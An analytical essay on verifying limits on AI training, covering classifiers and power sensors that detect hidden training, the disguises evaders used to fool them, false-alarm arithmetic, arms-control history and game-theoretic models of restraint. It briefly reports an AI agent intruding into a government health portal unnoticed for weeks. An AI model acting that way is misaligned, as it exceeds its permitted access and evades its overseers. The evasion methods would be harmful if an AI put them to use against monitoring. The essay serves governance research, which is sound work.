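The owner of a data centre could let a monitor read the chips' power draw, temperature and similar signals without showing anyone the model or the data. Satellite images are not enough to distinguish training from other work. If the chip readings were, a state could prove that it was complying with a limit on training while revealing little that would help an attacker.

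Training differs physically from inference, the use of a finished model to answer requests. During inference, the chips pass data forward through the model. During training, they also work backwards to calculate how each parameter should change, which takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass, and then update the parameters. Training on a text therefore takes roughly three times as much energy as processing it in inference. But a monitor can't identify training by high energy use alone, because the readings don't show how much text the chips have processed. It has to recognise patterns in the readings over time.

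### Nine chip models and five rounds

*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) tested whether training can be recognised from chip measurements, using 1,404 runs on nine models of Nvidia chip, from a laptop's graphics chip to the B200 used in data centres. Of these, 867 were training, 352 were inference and 185 were other work, such as scientific simulation, video rendering and cryptocurrency mining. Once a second, the chips' built-in monitoring software reported nine signals, including power, temperature, memory use and traffic to and from the rest of the computer.

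A program called a classifier learned from labelled examples to separate training from everything else. The researchers then played both monitor and evader for five rounds. In each round the evader devised new ways to disguise training, and the monitor retrained the classifier on examples of them. By the end they had 20 families of disguise and 421 disguised runs.

The classifier correctly labelled 98.2 per cent of 30-second stretches of readings from runs it had not learned from. Rahman and Tajdari introduce this headline figure as a baseline for undisguised runs, but it covers 1,396 of the 1,404 runs, so it must include most of the disguised ones. The classifier caught 98.9 per cent of training and wrongly flagged 3.06 per cent of other work.

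A real monitor would also meet disguises it had never seen, so the researchers tested the classifier on each family of disguises after leaving that family out of its examples. It recognised 95.2 per cent of the unfamiliar disguised training on average, although it caught only 59 per cent of one family from the first round. This average excludes two families from the fifth round, when the evader could study the internal workings of the previous classifier. The classifier recognised 43 per cent of one and 87 per cent of the other, the "43–87%" in the paper's abstract. Rahman and Tajdari describe the fifth round as a disaster scenario, equivalent to a developer infiltrating the regulator and stealing its classifier, though an intelligence service might well try that.

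After the classifier was trained on examples of a disguise, it detected every run that used that disguise. The researchers could label these examples because they had disguised the runs themselves. But a monitor in the field would get no examples of the disguises it had missed unless an informant or an inspection supplied them.

New hardware was less of a problem. A classifier trained on data from eight of the chip models recognised undisguised work on the ninth with at least 99 per cent accuracy.

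Another study from an ICML 2026 workshop, *Can GPU Telemetry Verify LLM Training?*, used a single chip and a different method. Its verifier learned only the pattern of power readings from a chip training Llama, Meta's family of language models, and then measured how far other work departed from that pattern. Training runs for Qwen, Alibaba's family of models, were close to it. Inference and training an image-recognition model were further away, and training BERT, an older language model, fell near the boundary. The verifier therefore learned to recognise one style of training rather than training in general. These distances don't show how often a monitor would be wrong.

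### Sensors outside the owner's control

Rahman and Tajdari's readings came from software that the chips' owner controls. In their test on a desktop computer, the reported power broadly agreed with readings from a smart plug. This is evidence that an honest owner's readings are accurate, but a dishonest owner could invent readings or replay old ones. Rahman and Tajdari assume that special hardware would prevent this. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, point out that such hardware does not yet exist.

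The monitor could instead bring its own sensor. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 and made 930 five-second recordings of ordinary work. Their classifier separated training, inference and other computing with 97 per cent accuracy, even for language models that were not in its training data. They found that the parameter update was the most recognisable part of training because it produces a short dip in power.

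They also recorded four kinds of disguise. They trained a classifier on three at a time and tested it on the fourth. It caught at least 99 per cent of the examples for three of the disguises, and between 48 and 88 per cent for the other. Adding a rule that looked for the dip raised that last figure to at least 98 per cent. The researchers designed the rule after seeing what the classifier had missed, so it may do less well against a disguise they haven't thought of. The disguises reduced the operator's training speed by between 28 and 69 per cent, which a government might accept.

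A sensor like this reduces the owner's privacy. The probe took about ten million readings a second, and other researchers have used physical measurements to recover a model's design. A slower sensor might reveal less, and Gargiulo and Kulp's accuracy was still about 95 per cent when they kept only one reading in 256.

Scher and Thiergart suggested a way to detect hidden training without guessing how it might be disguised. An inspector records a chip's power draw while confirming that it is doing permitted work, and a monitor later checks for departures from that recording. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested the idea on one chip running a small model. The operator declared what the chip was doing, and the monitor had been built only from recordings of declared work. The monitor detected all 188 episodes of hidden training, typically within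 three seconds.

It also raised only one alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, but the chip was active for only 29 minutes of that time. With so little inference measured, the true rate of false alarms during inference could be as high as six an hour. Even at one alarm per chip every 8.8 hours, a cluster of 145,000 chips with a sensor on each would produce more than 16,000 alarms an hour.

An alarm means only that the work was undeclared, and the monitor reacted just as strongly to undeclared work unrelated to AI. The monitor may also miss later training if the original recording included training. Kimpson therefore recommends that inspectors supervise the recording and test the monitor with training they know about.

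Even a correct alarm does not show how much training took place, which matters if the red line is a quantity of compute. In experiments on an Nvidia A100, Kimpson and colleagues found that even with a perfect power meter watching the chip, an operator could hide extra work equal to at least 41 per cent of its capacity.

### Runs split across cloud accounts

A developer that rents its chips may divide a large run among several accounts or cloud providers so that each part stays below a reporting limit. Seferis and Fist (2026) argue in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* that providers could catch this by combining records, most of which they already keep.

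Each provider would first compare a job with thresholds for total operations, operations per second and the speed of the connections between machines. A job above all three counts as training, and a job above one or two counts as potential training. For a legal limit of 10²⁶ operations, Seferis and Fist suggest a threshold of 10²⁴ for single jobs, so that providers also flag pieces as small as a hundredth of the limit. A second program then adds up a customer's suspect jobs that run one after another, or that run at the same time and exchange a lot of data. If the total exceeds the limit, or the combined speed is high enough to train a leading model in a reasonable time, the program marks the customer "to-be-inspected".

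Seferis and Fist propose algorithms but don't test them experimentally, so they have no measured error rate. They assume that fewer than ten providers can host large training runs, and that all of them check customers' identities and report large jobs to one another or to a regulator. They prefer false alarms to missed runs, and their approach would produce many false alarms. For example, a customer with 1,000 chips, each performing 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, would pass 10²⁴ operations in about 29 days, whatever the chips were doing.

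They say the method fails when the parts of a run can train with almost no communication. The distributed experiments they cite involved models of up to a billion parameters. Covenant-72B, a far larger model, has since been trained over the ordinary internet, although its participants still had to exchange data. The method is also of little use against a state that owns its data centres, because it can only be used to examine a provider's customers.

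### Why most alarms could be false

In Rahman and Tajdari's tests, about 97 per cent of alarms were correct, partly because most of the runs were training. A monitor checking data centres under an agreement, however, would expect forbidden runs to be rare.

As an illustration, suppose that a monitor makes 10,000 checks at sites where the rules allow no training, and that 10 of them concern forbidden runs. Suppose also that 98.2 per cent were the rate of correct answers for both forbidden runs and permitted work. The monitor would then get

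10 × 0.982 ≈ 10 true alarms

9,990 × 0.018 ≈ 180 false alarms

so only about one alarm in 20 would be real. With the classifier's measured rates for each kind of work, there would be about 306 false alarms, and one alarm in 32 would be real. If all ten runs used the hardest disguise, the monitor would catch only about four of them.

Repeating the check helps a lot if the errors are independent, meaning that a mistake in one check doesn't make a mistake in the next more likely. Suppose the monitor acts only when every check raises an alarm. The last column of the table shows what happens if half of the original false alarms come from permitted work that always looks like training.

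| Checks | True alarms | False alarms, all errors independent | False alarms, half from work that always looks like training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.8 | 180 | 180 |
| 2 | 9.6 | 3.2 | 91 |
| 3 | 9.5 | 0.06 | 90 |

With independent errors, three in four alarms are real after two checks, and nearly all are real after three. With the shared errors in the last column, about one in ten alarms is real, and further checks don't raise that share.

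The 2,880 half-minute windows in a day aren't independent checks, because the same chip may be doing the same misleading work in all of them. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) shows the effect on misses in a simulation of a power meter for a whole data centre. Chips that train together use power in a rhythm that repeats about once a second, and a program tracked that rhythm. It caught at least 96 per cent of undisguised runs in five-minute windows, at a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent.

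They then simulated 200 runs with the most effective disguise they had found and watched each one for a day. The program flagged 44 per cent within an hour, 75 per cent within six hours and 87 per cent by the end of the day. For 25 of the runs, the evidence was not building up, so the same test would have missed them however long it ran.

The same thing can happen with false alarms. Inference that processes requests in regular batches may have a rhythm like that of training and will look suspicious every time. In the simulation, innocent data centres set off only three alarms in 2,000 days of monitoring, but Kimpson and colleagues warn that false alarms at a real site could be more correlated. A second check is much more useful if it uses different evidence, such as network records or an inspector's look at the code.

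### What an alarm could justify

In the illustration, inspectors who followed up all 190 alarms would find nearly all the forbidden runs. That is a lot of inspections, but a mistaken one wastes some time and causes some embarrassment. Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly in nuclear safeguards, which starts an investigation but does not prove a violation. The operator may have made an innocent mistake or changed its work for a good reason.

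Used this way, the signal could support deterrence. An operator that broke the rule would face a 98 per cent chance of inspection, compared with about 2 per cent for one that followed it. If penalties came only after an inspection had confirmed a violation, operators would have a strong reason to comply.

A strike on the same evidence would hit a compliant site 18 or 19 times out of 20. If other intelligence had already raised the chance of a forbidden run to one in ten, the alarm would raise it to 86 per cent, provided the two kinds of evidence were independent. But one strike in seven would still hit a compliant site, and even a correct alarm would not show that the model was dangerous or nearly finished.

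A frightened government might attack anyway, because a single alarm implies about a 5 per cent chance of a forbidden run. If it expected any such run to make its rival dominant, and feared that outcome a hundred times more than the consequences of attacking, any chance above 1 per cent would be enough for it to attack. It would be safer for the two sides to agree, before anyone installs the sensors, on what happens after an alarm.

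The error rates in these calculations come from small experiments. Rahman and Tajdari used at most eight chips in one machine, the experiments with outside sensors used one chip, and the evidence for a whole data centre comes from a simulation. Large runs may be easier to recognise because their chips exchange so much data. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier caught at least 99.6 per cent of unfamiliar disguised training on several chips, but nobody has tested it on a cluster of thousands. All the chips in the experiments were made by Nvidia, whereas a site like Horinger uses Huawei's.

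The researchers also invented the disguises themselves. A state would have more engineers and more time, and would keep secret any disguise that worked. It might also falsify the readings, which Rahman and Tajdari assumed it could not do. An outside sensor makes the readings harder to falsify, but inspectors would need continuing access to the site to be sure nobody had tampered with the sensor. They would also need to know that every chip had a sensor, and a state could still train a model on chips it had never declared.

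## Nuclear tests, biological weapons and Iranian enrichment

Arms control negotiators had to deal with ambiguous evidence long before anyone proposed putting sensors on chips. In 1958 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union began talks on a permanent ban on nuclear tests. A test in the atmosphere spreads radioactive debris that other countries can collect. An underground test shakes the ground, which can be hard to tell from an earthquake.

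### Three inspections or seven

The CIA's *Policing Nuclear Test Ban* reports that experts thought enough seismic monitoring stations could identify and locate at least 90 per cent of disturbances as strong as a five-kiloton explosion or stronger. Smaller explosions would be much harder to identify. Even at five kilotons and above, ambiguous events might lead to as many as 100 requests for inspections a year. Inspectors would then have to visit the site and look for signs of a test.

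In 1960 the United States suggested 20 inspections a year and the Soviet Union offered three, according to Time's *World Test Ban Chronology*. The Soviet Union withdrew its offer the following year, saying the West wanted to send in "NATO spies". The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, accepted inspections again in December 1962, partly because of a misunderstanding. The U.S. State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII* recounts that the American negotiator Arthur Dean had discussed numbers informally with a Soviet minister, without an interpreter. The Soviets concluded that the United States would accept two to four inspections. Dean insisted he had said eight to ten.

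The American figure then fell quickly, from 10–12 to 10 and then to seven, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Towards a Test Ban*, written in March 1963. The U.S. State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation, January 16, among Foster, Fedorenko, and Tsarapkin* shows that a Soviet delegate had already argued that Washington's earlier figure had no foundation, since Washington itself had cut it in half.

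The Federation of American Scientists' *Progress in Nuclear Test Detection* (1963) reported that detection technology had advanced considerably since 1961, which gave Washington a good reason to ask for fewer inspections. But seismology could not show that seven inspections were enough or that three were too few.

Suppose that instruments leave 100 events a year unexplained, and that one of them is a secret test. If inspectors choose sites at random and always recognise a test when they visit one, seven inspections have a 7 per cent chance of finding it and three have a 3 per cent chance. If better instruments reduce the unexplained events to 20, the chances rise to 35 and 15 per cent. Three inspections with the better instruments would therefore be more likely to find the test than seven with the old ones.

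Whether 15 per cent is enough depends on what happens to a violator who is caught. By Becker's arithmetic, a 15 per cent chance of detection deters a secret test with a gain of 100 only if the penalty is above 667. At 35 per cent, a penalty above 286 is enough. American officials could accept three inspections if they thought exposure would badly damage Moscow, but might reject even seven if they expected other countries to forget about it within a year.

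Officials also had to decide how much cheating mattered. If a violator needed ten tests to develop a useful weapon, seven inspections among 100 unexplained events would find at least one test about 53 per cent of the time. Daley describes how opponents of a ban used real uncertainty about whether a violator could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. They could assume that this would be easy and call any remaining risk unacceptable. Supporters could reply that it would be difficult and that being caught would be damaging to the violator.

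In April 1963 the United States and Britain proposed seven inspections and seven automatic seismic stations, according to an official history from the LBJ Presidential Library (2025). The Soviet Union would accept no more than three stations. When the final talks opened on 15 July, Khrushchev ruled out any inspections. The treaty that the three governments signed on 5 August banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, and they continued testing underground. Seismologists later concluded that the monitoring network proposed in 1958, which nobody built, would have far exceeded governments' stated requirements for a complete ban.

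### Why inspections can look like spying

Khrushchev's complaint about spies had some merit. Coe and Vaynman describe a trade-off between transparency and security, in which an agreement also fails if inspections reveal so much that the inspecting state would rather use what it has learned than comply.

They express the other requirement, that monitoring must be good enough to deter cheating, as an inequality. Leaving out the discount they apply to future benefits, a state will not cheat if

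[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λ × g − k

where λ is the chance that secret arming succeeds in a given period and τ the chance that the other side detects an attempt that has not yet succeeded. S is the reward the agreement can offer for compliance, g the gain from becoming armed and k the cost of trying. The cheater loses the reward if the other side detects the attempt, and also if the attempt succeeds, because the model assumes that everyone then sees the new weapons.

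Suppose that S is 100, g is 400 and k is 5. If secret arming has a 10 per cent chance of success in each period, the other side needs at least a 28 per cent chance of detecting it. If the chance of success doubles to 20 per cent, the other side needs at least a 69 per cent chance. If the inspected state can safely allow only enough access for a 50 per cent chance of detection, an agreement is possible in the first case but not in the second. An AI project that might succeed quickly is more like the second case, and its owner might also be able to keep the finished model secret.

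In Coe and Vaynman's model, if inspections revealed nothing of military value, the two sides could always reach an agreement, however tempting it was to cheat. They could increase the monitoring until cheating was no longer worthwhile.

Negotiators sometimes reduced what inspections revealed. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere" to check a ban on medium-range missiles. The Soviet Union refused, and American officials eventually realised they could not accept their own proposal, because Soviet inspectors would see too much. In the second round of talks, the United States asked for access to only one missile factory. It also devised a sensor that could tell whether a missile leaving the factory was of the banned type without revealing the details of other missiles. The two governments signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty in 1987. The sensor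 only had to recognise a known type of physical object, which is easier than telling from a chip's power use whether someone is training a forbidden model.

The politics had changed too. Mikhail Gorbachev had come to power in 1985, and Soviet leaders concluded that inspections were more likely to embarrass the military than to weaken it. Vaynman argues in a later book that the uncertainty leadership changes create can help rivals reach agreements. Better sensors may therefore help little until governments want an agreement.

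### A weapons programme inside civilian industry

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons but allows research on vaccines and other peaceful work. It does not provide for inspections. A government that suspects a violation can complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

The Soviet Union signed the convention and then greatly expanded its weapons programme. Much of the new work went to Biopreparat, which posed as a civilian producer of medicines and vaccines. Ken Alibek, its former deputy director, later said that the whole programme employed about 60,000 people at its height, around half of them in Biopreparat. He also said that a plant at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan could have made 300 tonnes of anthrax agent in less than a year if war came. These are one insider's figures, and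 the 300 tonnes is planned capacity, not actual production.

Biopreparat was hard to detect despite its size because its equipment had ordinary uses. A fermenter can grow bacteria for a vaccine or for a weapon, and many Soviet factories used fermenters. The Stepnogorsk plant officially made pesticides and fertiliser. Managers gave most employees a cover story and told them only what their job required. To recognise a violation, a visitor might have needed to know which strain was growing in a vessel and why.

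Western intelligence agencies had suspicions from the mid-1970s, when American satellites photographed several plants that looked as if they might produce biological weapons. In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military site in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists found this plausible. In 1984 the United States publicly accused the Soviet Union of violating the convention. American scientists could map the victims only after the Soviet Union collapsed, when they showed that most had been downwind of the military site.

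Some of the countries keeping the convention did suspect the Soviet violation, but they could not prove it and badly underestimated its scale. The R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China* therefore overstates the case when it calls the violation "invisible" and claims that these countries never saw it coming. The United States had also damaged its own credibility in the early 1980s by accusing the Soviet Union and its allies of spreading toxins in South-East Asia and Afghanistan, in what became known as the "yellow rain" affair. Scientists found that much of the yellow residue from South-East Asia was bee droppings. Roberts writes that many friends and allies of the United States concluded from the affair that they could not trust it to handle evidence.

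The strongest evidence came from people inside the programme. In October 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain and described Biopreparat's real work. American and British experts visited four of its sites in January 1991. Their hosts had cleaned up beforehand and evaded many questions, but the visitors left convinced that the programme was continuing. Alibek moved to the United States in 1992, and the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted that year that the programme had existed.

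Defectors may also expose a secret AI project, but the Soviet biological weapons programme suggests that a government shouldn't count on one doing so in time. Tens of thousands of people worked in the programme, and about 15 years passed before a senior scientist described it to the West. Few workers knew enough to expose the whole programme, and leaving the Soviet Union was difficult and dangerous.

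A huge radar station near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, shows how much detection depends on the type of technology. American satellites found it in 1983, and its location and the direction it faced suggested that it violated a treaty on missile defence. The Soviet government admitted the violation in 1989 and agreed to dismantle the station. Biopreparat was far larger than the radar but harder to detect, because its facilities could be mistaken for vaccine factories. The National Institute for Public Policy's *Securing Compliance With Arms Control Agreements* uses the radar as one of four historical cases to answer Iklé's 1961 question, "After Detection—What?"

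### After detection

Iklé's 1960 study had considered four possible consequences for a violator: a turn in world opinion against it, a political response by the injured country, military measures by that country to restore the earlier balance, and military measures that went further. His article the following year dealt mainly with the proposed test ban. Roberts points out that Iklé wanted governments to prepare a response before they signed an agreement. His question was not a rhetorical one meant to show that arms control was useless, as some of its opponents have assumed.

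Iklé expected sanctions to affect cautious violators more than adventurous ones. He had little faith in world opinion, because "memory is so short". He thought the threat of a renewed arms race would deter better than a threat merely to restore the previous balance, but only if the injured country was visibly willing to bear the expense and danger itself. He also foresaw that an injured country might let a violation pass because a confrontation would endanger more important plans.

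This is largely what happened after Pasechnik defected. Britain and the United States pressed Gorbachev in private for access to the laboratories, because they did not want to weaken him publicly while he was reforming his country and negotiating other arms agreements. Their reasons were good, but the Soviet Union faced very minor consequences for one of the largest known violations of an arms-control treaty.

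### What makes a technology hard to control

Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, explain why a radar station and a fermenter pose such different problems. They classify 24 military technologies by how easily an observer can distinguish military from civilian uses, and by how far each technology is integrated into the armed forces and the civilian economy. Inspectors need closer access when the uses look alike, and that access exposes more unrelated secrets when the technology is widely used.

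| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to distinguish** | Long-range missiles since about 1970: agreements limiting numbers | Warships and aircraft: agreements checked by intelligence or restricted inspections |
| **Hard to distinguish** | Nuclear technology: agreements with intrusive inspections | Biotechnology since 1953, drones and cyber weapons: hardly any agreements |

Vaynman and Volpe describe a "dead zone" for arms control, where a technology has many uses and its military and civilian forms are hard to tell apart. The Biological Weapons Convention is the main exception, and its lack of verification fits their argument. Countries negotiated for years over adding inspections, but the talks failed, partly because of worries about commercial secrets and disputes over defensive research and export controls.

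A technology can move from one category to another. In 1964 American negotiators wanted inspections to verify a missile freeze, because Soviet missiles and space rockets used the same boosters and launch sites. By the early 1970s the missiles were in underground silos, and the space rockets were larger and launched from separate sites. The United States stopped asking for inspections and agreed to limits that satellites could check. Coe and Vaynman attribute this more to better satellites, but both changes probably helped.

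Civilian and military uses of nuclear technology are hard to tell apart, because the same centrifuges can enrich uranium for a power station or for a bomb. But the technology has few uses, so inspectors at an enrichment plant learn little about the rest of a country's armed forces. In the 1960s West German officials worried that inspectors working for the Soviet Union would steal commercial secrets, but they also saw that inspections could reassure Moscow and give it less reason to attack.

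### Iran's enrichment programme

Less than 1 per cent of natural uranium is the isotope uranium-235. Most power reactors need uranium with 3 to 5 per cent uranium-235, and a bomb usually needs about 90 per cent. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, Iran may not build nuclear weapons and must admit inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA).

In August 2002 an exiled opposition group revealed that Iran was building a secret nuclear site at Natanz, and IAEA inspectors visited it the following February. Iran argued that it did not yet have to declare the enrichment plant there, because its agreement required notice only 180 days before nuclear material arrived. The inspectors soon found other activities that Iran should have reported. American intelligence agencies concluded in 2007 that Iran had stopped designing a weapon in the autumn of 2003, mainly because of the pressure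 that followed these discoveries. This is good evidence that detection can deter, although the United States had also just invaded neighboring Iraq. Iran suspended enrichment too, but resumed it in 2006.

Exposure and threats also encouraged Iran to protect the programme. In September 2009 the American, British and French leaders revealed a second enrichment plant at Fordow, built inside a mountain. Iran told the IAEA that it had chosen a protected site because of the danger of military attack.

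Iran's opponents tried sabotage as well. Around the same time, a computer worm called Stuxnet damaged about 1,000 centrifuges at Natanz while showing the operators normal readings. Iran replaced them within months and kept enriching uranium. In April 2021 an explosion cut the power at Natanz. Iran blamed Israel and within days began enriching uranium to 60 per cent, closer to weapons grade than it had before.

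A 2015 agreement had a more measurable effect. Iran removed most of its centrifuges, limited enrichment to 3.67 per cent and accepted much closer monitoring. American officials estimated that Iran would need about a year to make enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb, up from two or three months. Sanctions and the threat of attack had helped persuade Iran to negotiate, so supporters of coercion can claim some of the credit. The United States left the agreement in 2018, and Iran began to exceed the agreed limits the following year.

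Inspectors reported the violations as they grew. By June 2025, according to the IAEA, Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, enough for about ten bombs if enriched further. Other governments knew roughly how much uranium Iran had, but not what its leaders intended to do with it. American intelligence officials had said in March that Iran was not building a weapon. Israel claimed that Iran was secretly taking steps towards one, and attacked on 13 June. On 22 June the United States bombed Natanz, Fordow and a site at Isfahan.

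Estimates of the damage differed widely. An early American military intelligence report put the delay at a few months, with low confidence. The director of the CIA said that Iran would need years to rebuild its main facilities, and the Pentagon later estimated one to two years. Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, thought that Iran could be enriching some uranium again within months. These estimates conflict less than they seem to, because a country can take years to rebuild a large plant but far less time to set up a small one, especially if its stock of 60 per cent uranium has survived.

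The strikes also made the programme harder to monitor. Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA in July 2025. Inspectors later returned to some undamaged sites but not to the bombed enrichment plants, and in February 2026 they still could not verify what had happened to the uranium enriched to 60 per cent. On 28 February, while Washington and Tehran were still holding nuclear talks, the United States and Israel attacked again and killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. A ceasefire began in April.

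Detection seems to have discouraged Iran from building a weapon, at least for a time, without persuading it to give up the means of making one. Sabotage and bombing delayed enrichment, but they also gave Iran reasons to build deeper underground, enrich further and admit fewer inspectors. Defenders of the strikes can answer that years of inspections had not stopped Iran's stockpile of enriched uranium from growing. But if American intelligence was right, Iran had not decided to build a bomb when it was attacked, and other governments may conclude that stopping short of a bomb offers little protection.

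### Where AI training belongs

AI training is hard to distinguish from permitted work, because both can run on the same chips. AI is also becoming widely integrated. A data centre may serve hospitals, banks and the armed forces, and an inspector checking one training run could learn about the other customers. Vaynman and Volpe therefore expect AI to fall in the dead zone and think attempts to control it will face insurmountable problems.

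Their verdict concerns military uses of AI, whose purpose may be visible only in the software. A limit on the size of training runs is somewhat easier to monitor. Daley places the computing behind advanced AI between missiles and biotechnology, since a large cluster is easy to see but can be used for many purposes. This seems right for now. As long as the most capable models need thousands of specialised chips at a few dozen sites, training resembles uranium enrichment, because outsiders can find the facility but need access to learn what it is being used for. If developers learn to train equally dangerous models on small clusters, training will become more like biotechnology.

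The comparison with enrichment has limits. The IAEA can calculate roughly how much uranium a bomb requires, but nobody can say how much compute a dangerous model requires, and better algorithms keep reducing the amount. Bombing can bury uranium or destroy centrifuges that take years to replace, whereas a developer can keep copies of a model in several countries. Supporters of MAIM cite the sabotage of Iran's program as a model for sabotaging AI projects, but Iran, unlike China and the United States, had no nuclear weapons with which to retaliate.

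Nuclear tests and biological weapons also differ from AI. An underground explosion happens in one place and leaves radioactive material for inspectors to find, whereas a training run leaves mostly records, which the operator can delete. AI companies, unlike Biopreparat, need customers and advertise what their models can do, so outsiders learn a good deal about commercial progress. They would learn much less about a government AI project that never released a product.

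Vaynman and Volpe suggest that states should regulate behaviour when they cannot verify limits on a technology. For AI, states might forbid certain attacks on other countries' computer systems instead of limiting training. Victims can sometimes detect such attacks in their own records, as Hugging Face did, without inspecting anyone's data centre. Vaynman and Volpe acknowledge that other states can then respond only after the damage is done. Governments might accept that for a single intrusion, but not for a model that could escape human control or give a rival lasting dominance.

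## Agreements to hold back and the detection of cheating

Rules about behaviour leave each government free to build the most powerful AI it can. Governments that think building it is too dangerous would have to agree to hold back, and each would worry that the others were cheating. In RAND's *Can AGI Rivals Hold Back?* (2026), Tobias Sytsma and Alvin Moon use game theory to work out when two rivals could keep such an agreement. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that matches people at most intellectual work.

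### Complying, racing or cheating

The model has two stages. First, each state chooses how much oversight to impose on its own AI industry beyond what its domestic policy requires. Then, in each period until AGI arrives, each state chooses whether to comply, race openly, or claim to comply while racing in secret. Neither state can directly observe the other's choice.

Oversight comes first because a government that doesn't know what its own companies are doing can't prove to a rival that they are complying. Sytsma and Moon therefore regard registers of computing equipment, licences, audits and incident reports as part of a country's security. Such oversight is difficult, because companies may not know what their own systems are doing. OpenAI took about 55 days to discover its agent's intrusion into the Australian Medicare portal, and a government that relied on the company's reports would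 have known no sooner.

Whether restraint is feasible depends on the state that has more to lose from transparency, so Sytsma and Moon suggest that its rival might help with technical assistance or shared monitoring systems. Doubt can also prevent an agreement that both states want, because neither has much reason to open its industry to scrutiny if it suspects the other never will.

Fear of catastrophe deters some cheating without monitoring, because a state that builds a dangerous system may be among its victims. Suppose cheating would bring a state 10 units of benefit but raise the chance of a disaster by one percentage point. If the disaster would do the state 2,000 units of harm, the added risk amounts to 20 units of expected harm, so the state holds back. But a government that trusts its engineers may see no added risk. Sytsma and Moon conclude that only detection can deter a state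 that cheats purely to reach AGI first.

The longer a secret project runs, the more likely monitors are to discover it. Suppose they have a 5 per cent chance of discovering it in any month, whatever happened in earlier months. The chance that they discover it within n months is 1 − 0.95ⁿ, which is about 26 per cent over six months, 46 per cent over a year and 84 per cent over three years. If the gain from cheating is 100 and the penalty 300, as in the first example of Becker's arithmetic, deterrence requires a chance of discovery above one third. The monitors would therefore deter a project that needed a year but not one that needed six months.

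Verification also deters cheating less as states come to believe that AGI is near, because less time remains to punish a cheater. Suppose, again only as an illustration, that one month of cheating is worth 10, that the agreement is worth 5 a month more to each state than an open race, and that discovery ends the agreement. A cheater then risks losing 5 for every month left before AGI. The last column of the table adds a penalty of 100 that applies after AGI arrives.

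| Months until AGI | Monthly chance of detection needed | With a later penalty of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 5% | 3% |
| 20 | 10% | 5% |
| 10 | 20% | 7% |
| 4 | 50% | 8% |
| 2 | 100% | 9% |
| 1 | No chance is high enough | 10% |

Sytsma and Moon recommend developing penalties of the kind in the last column, which tie a state's position after AGI to its conduct before. For example, states might share AGI's economic benefits only with those that had complied. Sytsma and Moon want governments to prepare these measures early, while the threat of ordinary punishment can still support them. But a cheater that reached AGI first might be strong enough to ignore the arrangement.

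### How much monitoring two rivals would pay for

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, derives an explicit condition for a pause between a leading country and a follower six months behind it. Both stop improving their AI but continue safety research, and either may secretly resume. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, assigns each country these values, all of them illustrative:

| Outcome for a country | Chance of catastrophe | Value without catastrophe | Cost | Payoff |
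|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 10% | 3 | 0.2 | C = 2.5 |
| It advances secretly and the rival doesn't respond | 20% | 5 | 0.8 | T = 3.2 |
| Both race | 40% | 3 | 0.8 | R = 1.0 |
| It pauses while the rival advances | 20% | 1 | 0.2 | S = 0.6 |

If monitors catch a cheater in time, the other country restarts its own programme and both get R. With p as the chance of that happening, complying is at least as good as cheating if

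C ≥ p × R + (1 − p) × T, which means p ≥ (T − C) ÷ (T − R)

In this example, the chance of detection needed to deter cheating is 0.7 ÷ 2.2, or about 32 per cent. The threat of an open race can therefore deter cheating even if monitors miss two attempts in three.

Monitors must make their discovery within the response window, which for a cheating follower is the time it needs to catch up with the paused leader, less the time the leader needs to restart. If they make discoveries at an average rate of m a month, the chance of one within a window of w months is 1 − e^(−mw), so deterrence requires m to be at least 0.383 ÷ w. But the countries also have to pay for the monitoring. In the example a rate of m costs each of them 27m, and neither will pay more than the 1.5 it gains from a pause rather than a race. The rate therefore can't exceed about 0.056, and an agreement is possible only if

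0.383 ÷ w ≤ 0.056, so w must be at least 6.9 months

The 5 per cent monthly chance in the earlier illustration corresponds to a rate of about 0.051 per month, close to the highest rate these countries would buy.

At the start of the pause the follower needs 12 months to catch up, so the condition holds easily. But Gan assumes that both countries keep installing chips and that computing power doubles every six months, which shortens the catch-up time. A follower that cheated after one year of the pause would catch up in 8.6 months, and one that cheated after two years would catch up in 5.7. The catch-up time becomes too short for the condition to hold at month 18.9. Halving the cost of monitoring delays this to month 31.8, while doubling it makes an agreement impossible from the first day. With the original monitoring cost, the condition holds until month 25.5 if both countries also carry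 out the same safety research and can verify that they do.

Even if monitoring made cheating not worthwhile on average, a country that tried it could still succeed. At the minimum level of monitoring, 68 per cent of attempts would go undetected until too late. At the highest level the countries would accept, monitors would still miss about half of the attempts made at the start of the pause. Missing only one in ten would take about three and a half times that much monitoring. Whether a 68 per cent miss rate is tolerable depends on whether governments weigh the decision as Gan assumes. A leader who valued the gain from cheating slightly more than Gan assumes would cheat, and would probably not be caught in time.

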